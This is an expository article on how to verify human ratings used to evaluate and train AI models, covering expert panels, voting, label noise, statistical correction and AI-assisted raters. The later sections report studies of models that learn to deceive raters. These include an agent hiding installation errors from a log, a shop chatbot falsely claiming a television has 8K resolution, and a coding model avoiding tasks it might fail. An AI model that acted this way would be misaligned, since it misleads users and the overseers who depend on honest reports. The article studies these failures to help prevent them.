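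A developer who builds tools for engineers or lawyers should probably prefer the expert ranking. It is harder to say whether experts saw something that other voters missed, because the two groups voted on different questions. Gu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the questions, using 108,176 head-to-head comparisons. They found that a voter's profession helped predict the vote even after accounting for the topic. But their topics were broad. An engineer who asks about securing a server cluster and a beginner who asks about a spreadsheet both count as asking about technology, so part of the remaining difference may still come from the questions. With so many votes, even a small effect would be statistically significant.

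### Who goes unheard

The people an answer harms most may be the least able to report it. Someone in hospital after taking a wrong dose is unlikely to open the app and click thumbs-down, and someone who died can't. If each report counts equally, a missing report of a death changes the score no more than a missing complaint about a bad recipe. To learn about serious harm, a company would need other sources, such as hospital records or reports from relatives.

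Dissatisfied users may also leave. Among Google's developers, those who stopped using the assistant tended to have written more negative messages in the previous four weeks, though the correlation was only 0.15. A company that asks users about outcomes a month later will reach a larger share of satisfied users than of dissatisfied ones.

Outcome feedback leaves out people who rejected the advice. In the worked example, users ignored 560 answers, of which 210 (38%) were wrong. Only 20% of the answers they followed were wrong, so a rejection is some evidence of a mistake. Some of the users who rejected advice may have known more than anyone who took it. A pharmacist who sees that a dose is dangerous will not take it just to rate the result. If the company counts only users who acted on the advice, it will include a patient who trusted the dose but not the pharmacist. It could count her rejection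 as an expert check if she said why the dose was wrong.

People without access to specialists have nobody to check a chatbot's answers, and may rely on the chatbot for that reason. In the Rutgers panel, health questions peak at about one in eight conversations at around 5 and 6 am, when most doctors' surgeries are closed. If a company accepts a rating only after a professional has confirmed it, it loses feedback from people without access to specialists. The loss may be growing in poorer countries. By May 2025, ChatGPT adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

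Rules for proving expertise can add to this loss. If MedArena excluded clinicians outside the US, whose credentials nobody verifies, its raters' qualifications would be more certain, but it would no longer get feedback on diseases and drugs that American doctors seldom see.

Language narrows the pool further. To check advice about a child's medicine in Hausa, a rater has to read Hausa and know how to dose children. Even widely spoken languages can lack ordinary ratings. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a chatbot comparison site that the French government set up to collect prompts and preferences in French. A language with a few million speakers and no such programme will have far fewer raters of any kind, and a company that accepts only doctors may have none. The company could have experts check a translation, but they would miss mistakes that the translator had corrected or introduced.

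A company can't tell how badly these groups fare from its existing ratings alone. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes a similar point about medical records. If one group of patients has fewer recorded diagnoses, the records alone can't show whether its members are healthier or whether doctors miss their illnesses more often. Finding out may take a separate study.

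### Questions of taste and value

Many questions have no ground truth for an expert to check. If someone asks for a birthday poem for his wife, he knows better than a professor of literature what she will like. His preference is the relevant evidence, and a company that counts only expert ratings discards it.

Such questions are common, though estimates vary with the definition. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an internal document obtained by The New York Times. According to that document, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those, or about 7% of all conversations, concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. In the 2025 study, Deming's figure for "Relationships and Personal Reflection" was only 1.9% of messages. Use may have changed, but OpenAI's published categories also count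 help with a personal message as writing, even if the user's real problem is their marriage.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected ratings on subjects where they expected people to disagree. In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and asked about their backgrounds and what they wanted from an AI. Participants then talked to some of 21 language models, all now outdated. They chose their own topics, but some conversations had to be about something that mattered to them or was controversial in their community. At the start of each conversation, they saw answers from up to four models and rated each from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

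Participants agreed much more about facts than about values. Most considered it important for an AI to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. When Kirk and colleagues asked participants how important it was for the AI to reflect their values, the average was 54 and answers varied widely. A company can therefore assume that nearly all users want correct facts, but not that they want the same treatment of abortion or religion.

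The ranking of the models depended on who was rating and what they discussed. A small open model called Zephyr did well on controversial topics and poorly when people could ask anything, while Claude 2 did the reverse. One version of Llama fell seven places when only participants in Asia were counted, and a Mistral model rose seven places when only participants in Africa were. Some of this is noise, because random groups of 100 people also produced noticeably different rankings. But preferences also differed among people who had asked nearly the same thing, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists.

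No model suited everyone. In the US sample, even the best choice of model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when shown with three others picked at random.

Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when a small group chooses for everyone. They drew groups of 10 to 100 participants, let each group's average ratings select a model, and measured how much other people liked that model. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. All-male groups chose worse for the US population than groups drawn from all Americans. Groups of 100 white participants chose well for the population as a whole, but their choices left non-white participants worse off, which did not show in the overall average.

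The researchers didn't test groups of experts, but an expert panel is also small and usually differs from the public in education and income. This may not matter for a factual question, because people with different values can find the same answer in a drug table. But on a question about values, the panel's preferences replace everyone else's. The choice of experts can matter too, since the three psychiatrists disagreed systematically about good care.

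PRISM has its own gaps. All its participants spoke English and worked for an online survey platform, and the sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated. The models were told to keep their answers under 50 words, which is too short for most advice about a marriage. Kirk and colleagues also led participants towards controversial subjects, so we should expect less disagreement in everyday use.

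There is also a good argument against relying entirely on users' preferences. Kirk and colleagues point out that people may want things that are bad for them because they are short-sighted or lack information. One example is the Claude users who liked a script for a difficult message until they sent it. OpenAI's researchers also reportedly warn that ChatGPT's relationship advice can inflame emotions. A user's rating is good evidence of what they wanted from the conversation, but weaker evidence of whether the advice was good for them. It hardly reflects the interests of other people involved, such as a wife the user was complaining about.

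Many personal questions also depend on facts that an expert can check. Suppose a woman asks an AI model whether to move her mother into a care home. A specialist can check the answer for accuracy on costs, legal rules and the risk of a fall, but the family must decide how much weight to give the mother's wish to stay in her own house. If the company asks the specialist for one overall score, it will train the model to weigh safety against independence as the specialist would. It can avoid this by asking the specialist only about the facts and asking the daughter whether the answer took account of what mattered to her and her mother.

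## When does a small verified sample beat a large unverified one, and can the two be combined?

A small verified sample is better when open ratings err consistently in one direction, because collecting more of them does not reduce that error. It loses its advantage when a company needs separate figures for many topics, or when the verified sample is itself heavily biased. A company can combine the two by having experts check a random sample of answers and using the results to correct the open ratings. It can also send each answer to the rater best able to judge it, or give ordinary raters AI help. These last two methods worked in a study of fact-checking but gave inconsistent results across a wider range of tasks.

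### Bias and sample size

Suppose a company wants to know what share of its model's answers are right. Its estimate will miss the true share by *b* + *e*. Here *b* is the bias, which stays the same however many ratings the company collects, and *e* is a random error that averages zero. The square of the miss is *b*² + 2*be* + *e*². The middle term averages zero, and the average of *e*² is the variance of a single rating, σ², divided by the number of ratings *n*. This gives

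Mean squared error = b² + σ²/n

For a yes-or-no quantity, σ² is at most 0.25, so 25 unbiased verified ratings have a mean squared error of at most 0.25/25 = 0.01. If open ratings are off by 10 percentage points on average, that bias alone adds 0.1² = 0.01 to their mean squared error, so they can't be more accurate than 25 verified ratings, however many are collected.

| Bias of the open ratings | Verified ratings that match any number of them | The same for 1,000 separate topics |
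|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 7 | 7,000 |
| 10 points | 25 | 25,000 |
| 5 points | 100 | 100,000 |
| 2 points | 625 | 625,000 |

Biases can be larger than this. The lay readers in the medical-advice study accepted about 92% of the AI answers, but physicians' assessments put only 56% in the high-accuracy group. If we take that grouping as ground truth, the readers were off by 36 points, and having experts check two randomly chosen answers would estimate the share of accurate answers as well as any number of such readers. The true bias is probably smaller, because many of the low-accuracy answers were only doubtful.

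But a verified sample that only matches a poor estimate is also poor. A mean squared error of 0.01 means a typical error of 10 points. If a company checks 25 answers and finds 70% right, the true figure could easily be 55% or 85%. Reducing the typical error to 2 points takes 625 checks, which would cost about $117,000 at the earlier estimate of $187.50 per full check.

A verified sample costs much more when each topic needs its own estimate. At the same price per check, 25 checks on each of 1,000 topics would cost $4.7 million, and the typical error on each topic would still be 10 points. A large set of open ratings with a 10-point bias would be equally accurate and cost far less.

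### When the verified sample is biased too

So far the verified sample has had no bias. If it has a bias *c*, its mean squared error is *c*² + σ²/*n*, and it beats an unlimited number of open ratings only when

n > σ² / (b² − c²)

If open ratings are off by 10 points, an unbiased verified sample needs 25 ratings to match their accuracy. A verified sample with a bias of 6 points needs 40, and one with a bias of 9 points needs 132. If its bias is 10 points or more, no number of ratings is enough. Selective reporting can easily produce a bias that large. In the earlier example, where unhappy users reported more often, the estimate from verified reports was 56% when the model's true accuracy was 70%, so open ratings with a 10-point bias would have been more accurate.

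As with selective reporting, a bias that affects two models equally cancels out when a company compares them. Suppose model A is right 70% of the time and model B 65%, and raters approve of each model's answers 15 percentage points more often than they are right. Approval is then 85% for A and 80% for B, so the 5-point difference is still correct. By the formula used for the Kenyan trial, the company would need about 1,400 verified ratings per model for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, so open ratings are the sensible choice here.

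The bias no longer cancels if one model is more persuasive. If raters' errors inflate B's approval by 22 points, it rises to 87% and B beats A. This makes it especially risky to compare a model with a version trained to win approval, since that training can make wrong answers more persuasive.

### Why extra votes don't remove shared mistakes

Companies often collect several ratings of each answer and take the majority. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, made this cheap. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) bought 21,690 judgements about language there for $25.82. They collected ten judgements of each item and compared them with experts' labels.

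In one task, workers scored the emotions in news headlines. The average of four workers' scores agreed with the experts about as well as a single expert did, but for fear, even ten workers did not reach that level of agreement. In another task, workers chose the meaning of "president" in 177 passages. Their majority disagreed with the official label only once, by nine votes to one, and in that case the official label was wrong because it classed the Egyptian president as the head of a company.

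These tasks suited ordinary raters because any fluent reader can tell whether a passage is about a country or a company. The emotion scores also had no ground truth beyond other people's impressions, so agreement with experts was the only standard.

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out when voting helps. If 2*N* + 1 raters each have a probability *p* of being right, the probability that the majority is right is

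q = Σ C(2N + 1, i) × p^(2N + 1 − i) × (1 − p)^i, summed from i = 0 to N

Here *i* is the number of wrong votes, and C counts the ways of choosing which raters cast them. With *p* = 70%, a majority of three raters is right 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven 92%. If *p* is below 50%, a majority is right less often than a single rater. The people who could not check the drug dose in the first section chose the right answer 25% of the time, so a majority of eleven would be right about 3% of the time.

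A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best rater alone. If three raters are right 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, their majority is right 80% of the time. This supports restricting ratings when a company knows who the best rater is.

The formula assumes that raters err independently and that all items are equally hard; Sheng and colleagues acknowledge the second assumption. Suppose instead that raters are right 80% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, which contain a common misconception. Their average accuracy is still 70%. As the number of raters grows, the majority becomes right on all the ordinary questions and wrong on all the misleading ones, so its accuracy approaches 80% rather than 100%.

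In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 475 people to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. With about five ratings per sentence, the majority was right 80.6% of the time. If the raters' mistakes had been independent, five votes would have given about 90%.

One way to express the loss is to ask how many independent votes a panel is worth. For *k* raters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the standard formula is

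Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine language models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, was neutral towards it or contradicted it. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could raise this to 2.6 at most. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

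Kohli estimates that human panels do better, with ten people worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. This estimate may be too high, because the study treated the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators as correct, so any mistake that most of them shared counted as correct.

More accurate judges can be less independent, and adding weaker judges to gain independence can lower accuracy. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that were each right 91–93% of the time on a set of preference questions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent votes. A panel of six leading models and five weaker ones was worth 3.8, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

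Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share and to choose a voting rule. When they applied their method for choosing a rule to eight sets of factual questions, it picked an ordinary majority every time. The trusted examples are therefore more useful for showing how far to trust a majority than for finding a better voting rule.

### Random and systematic errors in training

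The same distinction matters when a company trains a reward model. Suppose 75% of raters prefer the right answer, but a quarter of all votes flip at random because people misread the question or click the wrong button. The right answer still gets 62.5% of the votes. In general, if a share ε of votes flip, a true preference *P* becomes

P′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

The better answer stays ahead as long as fewer than half the votes flip. If a fraction ε of the votes flip, the company needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many votes to see the lead as clearly as it would with no flips. That is four times as many when 25% flip and 25 times as many when 40% do.

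More votes don't help if the errors tend to favour the same kind of answer. If 40% of the raters always choose the longer answer and the right answer is shorter, the right answer's share of the votes falls from 75% to 45%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model will learn such errors when they come from conditions that raters share. In its example, a bias moves a preference from 50% to 53%. This adds only about 0.12 to the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers, but training then favours every answer with the same feature.

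Experiments support the claim that reward models tolerate random errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences and corrupted some of the labels at random. On RewardBench, a test where guessing scores 50%, accuracy was 80% with a quarter of the labels corrupted, 76% with half and 72% with three quarters. When all the labels were random, it fell to 53%. Accuracy fell less on safety questions than on reasoning and difficult chat questions.

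In the same experiment, a systematic shift in the rating scale hardly mattered. This is consistent with the argument about directional errors, because a strict rater who marks everything down still prefers the same answer, while a rater who rewards length may prefer a different one.

Systematic errors do more damage when a model can exploit them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) deliberately added mistakes to an automatic checker and trained two models against it. Random mistakes slowed training but led to similar final performance. A rule that rejected correct answers in English had the same effect, because the model could still earn rewards for other correct answers. But when the checker accepted certain wrong answers, such as those containing a particular keyword, training stalled or performance collapsed.

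A review of such experiments, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), concludes that the error rate matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce the error. It adds that random errors can also lower final performance when the training budget is fixed. Most of this evidence concerns automatic checkers, which make the same mistake every time. People are less predictable, so a model may find it harder to exploit their errors, but it can still exploit a widely shared preference for confident or flattering answers.

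Developers can't rely on software to filter out systematic errors. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots to walk and run using preferences between pairs of movements, after corrupting 10–40% of the preferences. Some of the errors they introduced were systematic, depending on features of the movements such as how similar the two in a pair were. A leading method for removing random errors did significantly worse under some of these systematic errors, and methods with no filter beat it in most settings. However, for the walking robot, one kind of systematic error was easier to filter than random errors.

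Some rating errors are almost impossible to detect. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested a method that gives suspicious votes less weight. In simulations, it caught wrong votes more reliably when one answer was more clearly better, but no method could undo errors on close calls. Those errors do little harm if the two answers really are nearly equal, but they do more if the answers only look equal to a rater who can't check them.

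*CleanRM* (2026) proposes training a reward model on many noisy labels together with a few clean ones, on the grounds that error rates differ from question to question. Another option is to use people's judgements to repair the training examples. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) found that a common form of preference training failed when supervision was unreliable, whereas replacing faulty examples improved the model. The result held with human workers under time pressure.

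The best way to divide a training budget between correct labels and less reliable ones depends on the size of the budget. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) assumed that a correct label costs $1 and a less reliable one costs 10 cents. A small language model supplied the less reliable labels, and a larger model learned first from these and then from the correct ones. The table shows the best results on three sets of questions with known answers.

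| Budget | Accuracy of the trained model | Share of labels that should be cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

If the company has very little money, it can't buy enough correct labels to teach the model the task, so it should buy only cheap ones. With a medium budget, it should buy both, because cheap labels teach the model roughly what to do and correct ones fix some of the remaining mistakes. If it has plenty of money, it should buy only correct labels, because cheap ones add nothing.

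Stronger models seem to reach the last stage sooner. GPT-4o mini, now outdated, scored 92% on a general knowledge test after training on about ten correct examples, probably because it already knew most of the answers. Mallen and Belrose caution that differences in OpenAI's training service may also have contributed. Their cheap labels came from a model, so a company choosing between two kinds of human rating might need to switch at quite different budgets.

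### Correcting open ratings with a random sample

To measure accuracy, a company can use a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. They designed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements, but it works equally well with open ratings and expert checks. The company averages the open ratings of all its answers. It then has experts check a random subset and adds the average gap between the verified and open ratings in that subset:

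Estimate = average open rating of all answers + average (verified rating − open rating) in the subset

Suppose ordinary raters have judged 100,000 answers and approved of 80%. The company picks 400 answers at random, and experts check them with these results:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rater approved | 260 | 64 |
| Ordinary rater rejected | 12 | 64 |

The ordinary raters approved 324 of these answers (81%), but only 272 (68%) were right. Their approval rate was 13 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 100,000 answers is 80% − 13% = 67%.

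The 95% confidence interval around the estimate extends on each side by

1.96 × √(σ²_gap/n + σ²_open/N)

In the example, *n* is 400, *N* is 100,000, and the variances are 0.173 for the gap and 0.16 for the open ratings, which gives a margin of 4.1 points. The expert checks alone would give an estimate of 68% with a margin of 4.6 points.

The correction therefore removes the 13-point bias, but the open ratings add only a little precision. Without them, the company would need about 500 expert checks to get the same margin, so they save about 100 checks, or roughly $19,000 at $187.50 each. The ratings are worth using if the company already has them, but if it buys 100,000 just for this purpose, it shouldn't pay more than about 19 cents each.

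Very poor open ratings can make the original method less precise than the expert checks alone. Suppose half the answers are accurate, and raters accept 95% of the accurate answers and 87% of the others, as the lay readers of medical advice did. With 400 expert checks, the original method has a margin of error of 5.3 points, compared with 4.9 for the checks alone.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by multiplying the open ratings by a weight λ in both parts of the formula. A weight of 0 ignores them, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the weighted scores are biased. In the first example, the best weight is about 0.64, which reduces the margin to 3.8 points. In the medical example, it is about 0.24, and the open ratings then save about 2% of the expert checks.

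Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when an AI judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction of this kind can reduce the amount of ground-truth data needed by more than half. A company should also consider the quality of its open ratings when planning its sample size. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who treat predictions as ground truth will collect too few verified labels.

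The method depends on the checked answers being a random sample of all the answers, and answers that users volunteer are not. In the first example, suppose experts checked only volunteered answers, and users were three times as likely to volunteer a wrong answer as a right one. The average gap would be about −27 points instead of −13, so the company would estimate an accuracy of 53% instead of 67%.

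The company therefore has to choose the answers at random and get a verdict on nearly all of them. Experts can check whichever answers are chosen, though some will be impossible to verify. Outcome feedback is harder to use this way, because the person who received a chosen answer may never have followed the advice or may not reply.

The lottery doesn't have to give every answer the same chance of being checked. A company could check medical answers ten times as often as others, provided it gives each checked medical answer a tenth of the weight of other checked answers in the overall average. It also has to keep the checked answers separate from the data used to train an automatic rater. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method is valid only if the predictions are independent of the data used for the correction. An AI judge trained on the experts' 400 verdicts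 would match those verdicts unusually well, so the gap between the judge and the experts would look too small.

A single correction can also help with many topics, if the open ratings have a similar bias on all of them. Suppose the bias averages 10 points and varies between topics with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the company has plenty of open ratings on each topic, it can estimate the average bias from 400 random checks and subtract it from every topic's rating. The typical error on a topic is then about 4.5 points, compared with 10 points for the 25,000 separate checks. If the standard deviation is instead 15 points, because raters judge recipes well and drug doses badly, the separate checks are more accurate. The company could compromise by estimating one correction for medicine, another for law and so on.

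This method measures a model without changing it. *ABC-Align* (2026) applies the idea to preference training in a synthetic experiment, where an artificial teacher labels pairs of items and the researchers control how biased it is. Real raters are a harder test because their biases may change as the model learns their preferences.

### Sending each answer to the right rater

A company can also try to get a better verdict on each answer by choosing who judges it, rather than correcting an average. Jain and colleagues tested a simple way to divide the work between people and an AI rater that could search the web. They ran the AI 50 times on each of the 1,918 sentences from Gemini and took its most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of correctly formatted runs that gave that verdict. If the confidence was 62% or lower, they used the human majority's verdict instead.

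| Who judged the sentences | All 1,918 | The 280 with low AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Human majority alone | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |

The improvement equals the share of cases that go to people multiplied by their advantage over the AI on those cases. Here it is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points. People were less accurate than the AI overall but still useful, because the AI's confidence showed where they were likely to do better.

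That confidence is a weaker guide on other tasks. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions about facts, bias, deception, unsafe actions by AI agents and other subjects. Rishub Jain was the project's lead researcher and had also co-led the earlier study.

The majority vote of three people was right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Because they often failed on different questions, a perfect router that always picked whichever was right would have scored 78.0%. Real routers can only estimate which is right. The researchers tried 260 combinations of data, models and confidence measures. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI working alone. Some combinations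 helped, but none came close to the perfect router consistently.

Routing by confidence also misses confident mistakes, since the company never sends them to a person. To find out how common they are, the company has to check a random sample of the answers the AI was sure about. The company also can't use the verdicts on routed answers to estimate overall accuracy, because those answers are harder than the rest.

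People can be wrong on the hard cases too. *RLTHF* (2025) asks people to label only the preferences that a reward model finds difficult, then retrains the reward model and repeats. It reports that wrong human labels mix with these difficult cases and are likely to spread through later rounds. The method reduces each person's workload, which should leave more time to label carefully. But it sends raters the questions they are most likely to get wrong, so the company may need raters who can verify the answers to those questions.

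### Helping ordinary raters to check

AI help could let some ordinary raters verify answers by finding the evidence for them. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help, mainly on the 280 sentences that were difficult for the AI. Some raters saw only search results and quotations from web pages. Others also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence, or two opposing arguments.

Showing raters only the evidence worked best. The evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own verdict was right, and did not measurably lower it when the verdict was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were about 86% accurate when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. Showing raters opposing arguments avoided this harm but did not improve their accuracy.

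When evidence-assisted raters judged the 280 difficult sentences by majority vote, accuracy on the full set rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. This is the strongest result for combining the two methods, but the ground truth was the judgement of carefully chosen human raters. If those raters relied on the same web pages, they could have made some of the same mistakes as the people in the experiment.

In a later round, after the same pool of raters had more practice, their unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and evidence no longer improved it significantly. Showing them the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate on the difficult sentences. Routing still helped, reaching 90.3% accuracy. For a company with regular raters, training may therefore replace some of the help.

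Shi and colleagues tested two more directive kinds of help. In one, Claude Sonnet suggested up to three answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Google's Gemini split the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with suggested answers and 64.5% with smaller questions.

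These averages hide a drop in human accuracy on the questions the models got wrong, where people were most needed. On questions Sonnet got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with its suggestions. On questions Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the smaller questions. People did better with help on questions the models already got right, but a company gains little from human ratings that repeat its AI's output.

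Offering alternatives didn't prevent this. On questions about whether a model was lying, when the AI's first choice was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time. Dividing the task into smaller questions often left raters little to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

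Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, so the results depend heavily on the task. The comparisons are also observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the change. The contrast with the DeepMind study still makes sense, because the assistants in the later study could not search the web and so mostly gave raters suggested answers, while the most useful help in the earlier study gave raters material they could check.

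A company that tests an assistant should therefore look separately at the cases where the AI is wrong. Raters could also record their own verdict before they see the AI's, a step Shi and colleagues suggest testing. If a rater then changes a correct verdict to match the AI's wrong one, the company can see that the assistant caused the mistake.

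## Can simulated outcomes or records of behaviour replace a verifying rater?

Simulated outcomes and records of behaviour can each partly replace a verifying rater, but mistakes go uncorrected when the simulator contains the same error or the user never notices it. In one set of experiments, small shopping chatbots became much more honest when simulated customers rated them after learning whether their purchases were suitable. However, the simulation relied on a table of correct product features, and most real advice has no such table to check it against. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its models on whether programmers accept and keep the suggested code. This produces far more feedback than asking for ratings, but programmers can keep faulty code, and one of Cursor's models learned to avoid tasks it was likely to fail.

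### When the rater sees only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF teaches an AI when the rater sees only part of what happened. The rater relies on a belief about the rest, so training rewards work that looks good given that belief.

In their main example, an AI agent installs two programs on a user's computer, and the rater reads the log afterwards. The agent can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. If the second program doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose the rater would score a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −8 and no attempt 0, and believes there is a 20% chance that such a log hides a failure. The log's expected score is then 0.2 × −8 = −1.6, which is higher than −5, so training rewards hiding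 the error. Hiding it would lower the agent's score only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 62.5%.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. If a successful installation leaves no message and the rater assumes that silence means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, and they call the hiding of errors *deceptive inflation*. They prove that if training on such ratings prefers some worse behaviour to the best one, at least one of these two faults must occur. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, and it rests on an identity:

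Apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

For example, the best behaviour might be worth 8 points but look worth 7 to the rater, while the trained behaviour is worth 6 but looks worth 9. The rater has gone from underestimating by 1 point to overestimating by 3.

A developer who knew exactly what the rater believed could correct for those beliefs. In four test cases with a simulated rater, ordinary training never produced the best behaviour. Corrected training produced it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. But no correction can recover information that the ratings never contained. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so even unlimited ratings can't show whether the user minds errors being hidden.

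### Rating the result instead of the promise

A person who asks for advice must also guess what will happen next, and the adviser can influence that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate, a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

*Foresight value* is what the user expects, when the conversation ends at time *T*, the advice to be worth. *Hindsight value* is what the advice has turned out to be worth *N* steps later.

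Foresight value = E_P[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], summed from t = T to T + N

Hindsight value = E_W[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], summed from t = 0 to T + N

Here *r* is the benefit to the user of taking action *aₜ* in situation *sₜ*, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, gives later benefits less weight. E is an average over possible futures. In the foresight value, those futures come from *P*, the user's predictions, which depend on what the AI has just told them. In the hindsight value, they come from *W*, how the world actually responds.

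A chatbot can raise the foresight value of a television by claiming that it has 8K resolution when it has only 4K. The claim may change what the customer expects and buys, but not the television itself, and it lowers the rating once the customer learns the truth. A simulated outcome can remove the incentive to raise false hopes just as a real one does, provided that the simulator works out the result from the product and the customer's choice, without seeing the chatbot's description. Otherwise, an exaggerated description could inflate the simulated outcome too.

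Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings approach the true comparison between two answers as the number of simulated steps, *N*, grows. Events after the simulation ends can change the comparison by at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference, where *γ* is the discount factor. After 20 steps, this limit is 11% if *γ* is 0.9, but still 81% if *γ* is 0.99. Advice with lasting effects therefore needs a very long simulation. The proof also depends on people judging past benefits correctly, which they can't do when a defect is invisible.

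### Three televisions and a simulated customer

Liang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated shop. A customer chooses one of three products or buys nothing. The customer has one essential requirement and may also want the lowest price. The customer can learn about the products' features only by asking the chatbot, which has some incomplete information about them.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small and now outdated models, to act as the shop's chatbot. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers. For each requirement, it talked to two chatbots, decided what to buy from each and then judged which shop had given better service. In the immediate-feedback version, it made this judgment without any further information. In the version with *partial hindsight*, it was first told whether the products it had bought met the requirement.

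The researchers scored the customer's real benefit, or utility, as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. A suitable product scored 1 if price didn't matter. If price did matter, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

One customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both had it, and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B cost $1,010, but the shop didn't list its resolution. Buying C would score 1,438 / 1,438 = 1, and buying A would score 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that B had 8K, so the customer bought B, which scores −1 because the researchers treat the claim as false. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

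The table gives average results for Llama-2-7B, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO trains the chatbot using a reward model, and DPO trains it directly on the customers' choices.

| Feedback used in training | Algorithm | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Immediate | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
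| Partial hindsight, weaker simulator | PPO | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers gave almost perfect ratings to the chatbots that served them worst, and a company that chose between these chatbots by customer satisfaction would have picked the wrong one every time. Under PPO with immediate feedback, customers would have done better to buy nothing. At least 71% of them must have bought something unsuitable, because only unsuitable purchases score below zero and none scores below −1.

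### Two hundred people try the chatbots

The researchers then recruited 200 people online to use two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and one with partial hindsight. They told each participant what the product had to do. The participant could ask about the required feature or the price, read a reply the chatbot had generated in advance, and then buy or leave. Participants rated the service straight away. Buyers then learned whether the product was suitable, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

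| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

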